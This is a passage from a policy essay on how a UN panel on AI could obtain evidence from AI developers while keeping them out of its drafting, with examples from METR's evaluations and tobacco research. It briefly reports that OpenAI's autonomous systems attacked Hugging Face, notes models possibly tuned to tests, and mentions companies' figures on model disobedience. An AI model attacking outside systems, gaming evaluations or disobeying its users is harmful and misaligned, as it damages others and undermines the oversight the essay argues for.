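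Seeing a draft early helps a company more than being allowed to comment on it. Tobacco companies used what they learned about IARC's study to rehearse a press campaign. A developer should therefore see only the passages about its own evidence, and only a short time before publication. Morse and colleagues would allow too much access. They proposed an industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft of the whole report. The council could also add footnotes if all its members agreed. The footnotes seem harmless, since readers would know who wrote them, but the meetings would give a whole industry months to prepare its response.

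A company that must list every test it runs can still get around all seven rules by not running a test whose result it fears. METR has acknowledged that disclosure requirements could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. The panel's best response is to publish its questions long before it needs the answers. A developer that still has no result must then say that it did not investigate the question, and the panel can include that statement in its report.

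### Would outsiders misread the data?

Outsiders sometimes misunderstand the evidence they are given, and people who want company experts on the panel would raise this as an objection. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has pointed out that a tester who examines only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. A developer's engineer would probably spot such a mistake at once, and the rule on factual corrections lets her point it out.

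Outsiders can also ask the developer questions before they write. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks earlier in 2026. It received 110 pages of extra material, and the company answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. That is a lot of work for one chapter on one company's models, so a panel that reports every year would have to choose which figures to examine this closely.

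Insiders don't always know what their data mean. When METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index of model abilities, recent scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Including other developers' models brought this down to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, the difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR says its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain about how to read much of the redacted evidence, so a seat on the panel would have let Anthropic's researchers vote on a question they were unsure about themselves.

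The objection is stronger when the panel gets the facts right but draws a bad inference from them. A company engineer can point out the error in a published comment, but the panel may not understand her, and under these rules she can't keep arguing until it does. The panel will sometimes be wrong for this reason, but it can make fewer such mistakes by questioning her in person and keeping a record of what she says.

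### Would developers stop supplying evidence?

The autumn's agreements suggest that some developers will help a panel even if it gives them no say in its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI opened internal systems to outsiders and got no vote on the findings. They insisted on protecting secrets, and a panel can agree to that without giving up control of its conclusions.

But both companies were under unusual pressure. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, and the details had alarmed the public, as NPR reports. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They could also choose whom to let in, and a company would be much less comfortable admitting a forty-member UN panel, some of whose members work for rival firms, than admitting METR.

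Google and Meta took part in the earlier METR exercise, which let companies leave quietly and approve the facts that METR published. Neither has announced terms like Anthropic's October terms in the agreements described here, so a panel that names every refusal might lose some of the companies that the softer terms attracted. It could then miss a danger that only one of those companies had noticed.

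Giving developers a drafting role would be a poor way to prevent the loss. Philip Morris had years of contact with the scientists studying second-hand smoke and still kept its rat experiments to itself. If a developer will share figures only in return for influence over the sentence that reports them, readers have little reason to trust that sentence. Regular meetings would encourage sharing while giving developers less influence over the text. Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more when a panel talks to them at set intervals, and the panel can do that without showing them a draft. For the most sensitive findings, METR has suggested sharing in tiers, so that some information goes only to governments or trusted intermediaries.

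The panel can also press developers to answer by putting the same question to every large developer at once and publishing a table of who answered. A developer that monitors what its models do for customers must have figures on disobedience, so it would struggle to explain a blank entry. This would work better on companies that sell to governments and banks than on one whose customers don't care whether it answered.

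### What the UN panel could do now

The UN panel could adopt the rules about its own writing before its next report, due in May 2027. Tucker and colleagues say its remit allows it to publish its method, keep a record of submissions and feedback, and make disagreement visible. Publishing its questions early and labelling its sources would take little more than time. It could also stop describing conversations with company engineers as informal consultation and start keeping notes that readers can see.

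Tucker and colleagues leave it to the member states and the UN Secretariat to arrange full declarations of interest and a committee that can order recusal. Without waiting for either, the panel's members could agree not to draft passages about their own employers' products, and the eight with company posts could publish their declarations.

The rules on obtaining evidence are harder to adopt under the present mandate, because the panel must analyse "existing research", which may not include a developer's unpublished spreadsheet. The panel could do as IARC does and ask the company or an evaluator to publish the figures first. It can also invite developers to submit signed lists of studies and decline to rely on figures from those that don't. It can cite METR's reports as soon as they appear, but it has no authority to run tests and would need money to commission its own evaluator.

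Governments could give the panel the authority and the money when they review it in 2027. They would also have to decide how it protects confidential records, because no company will show such records to forty people on a promise alone. Even then, the General Assembly could only ask developers to cooperate. Making a signed list compulsory would require national or EU law, and a regulator willing to punish an officer who signed a false list.
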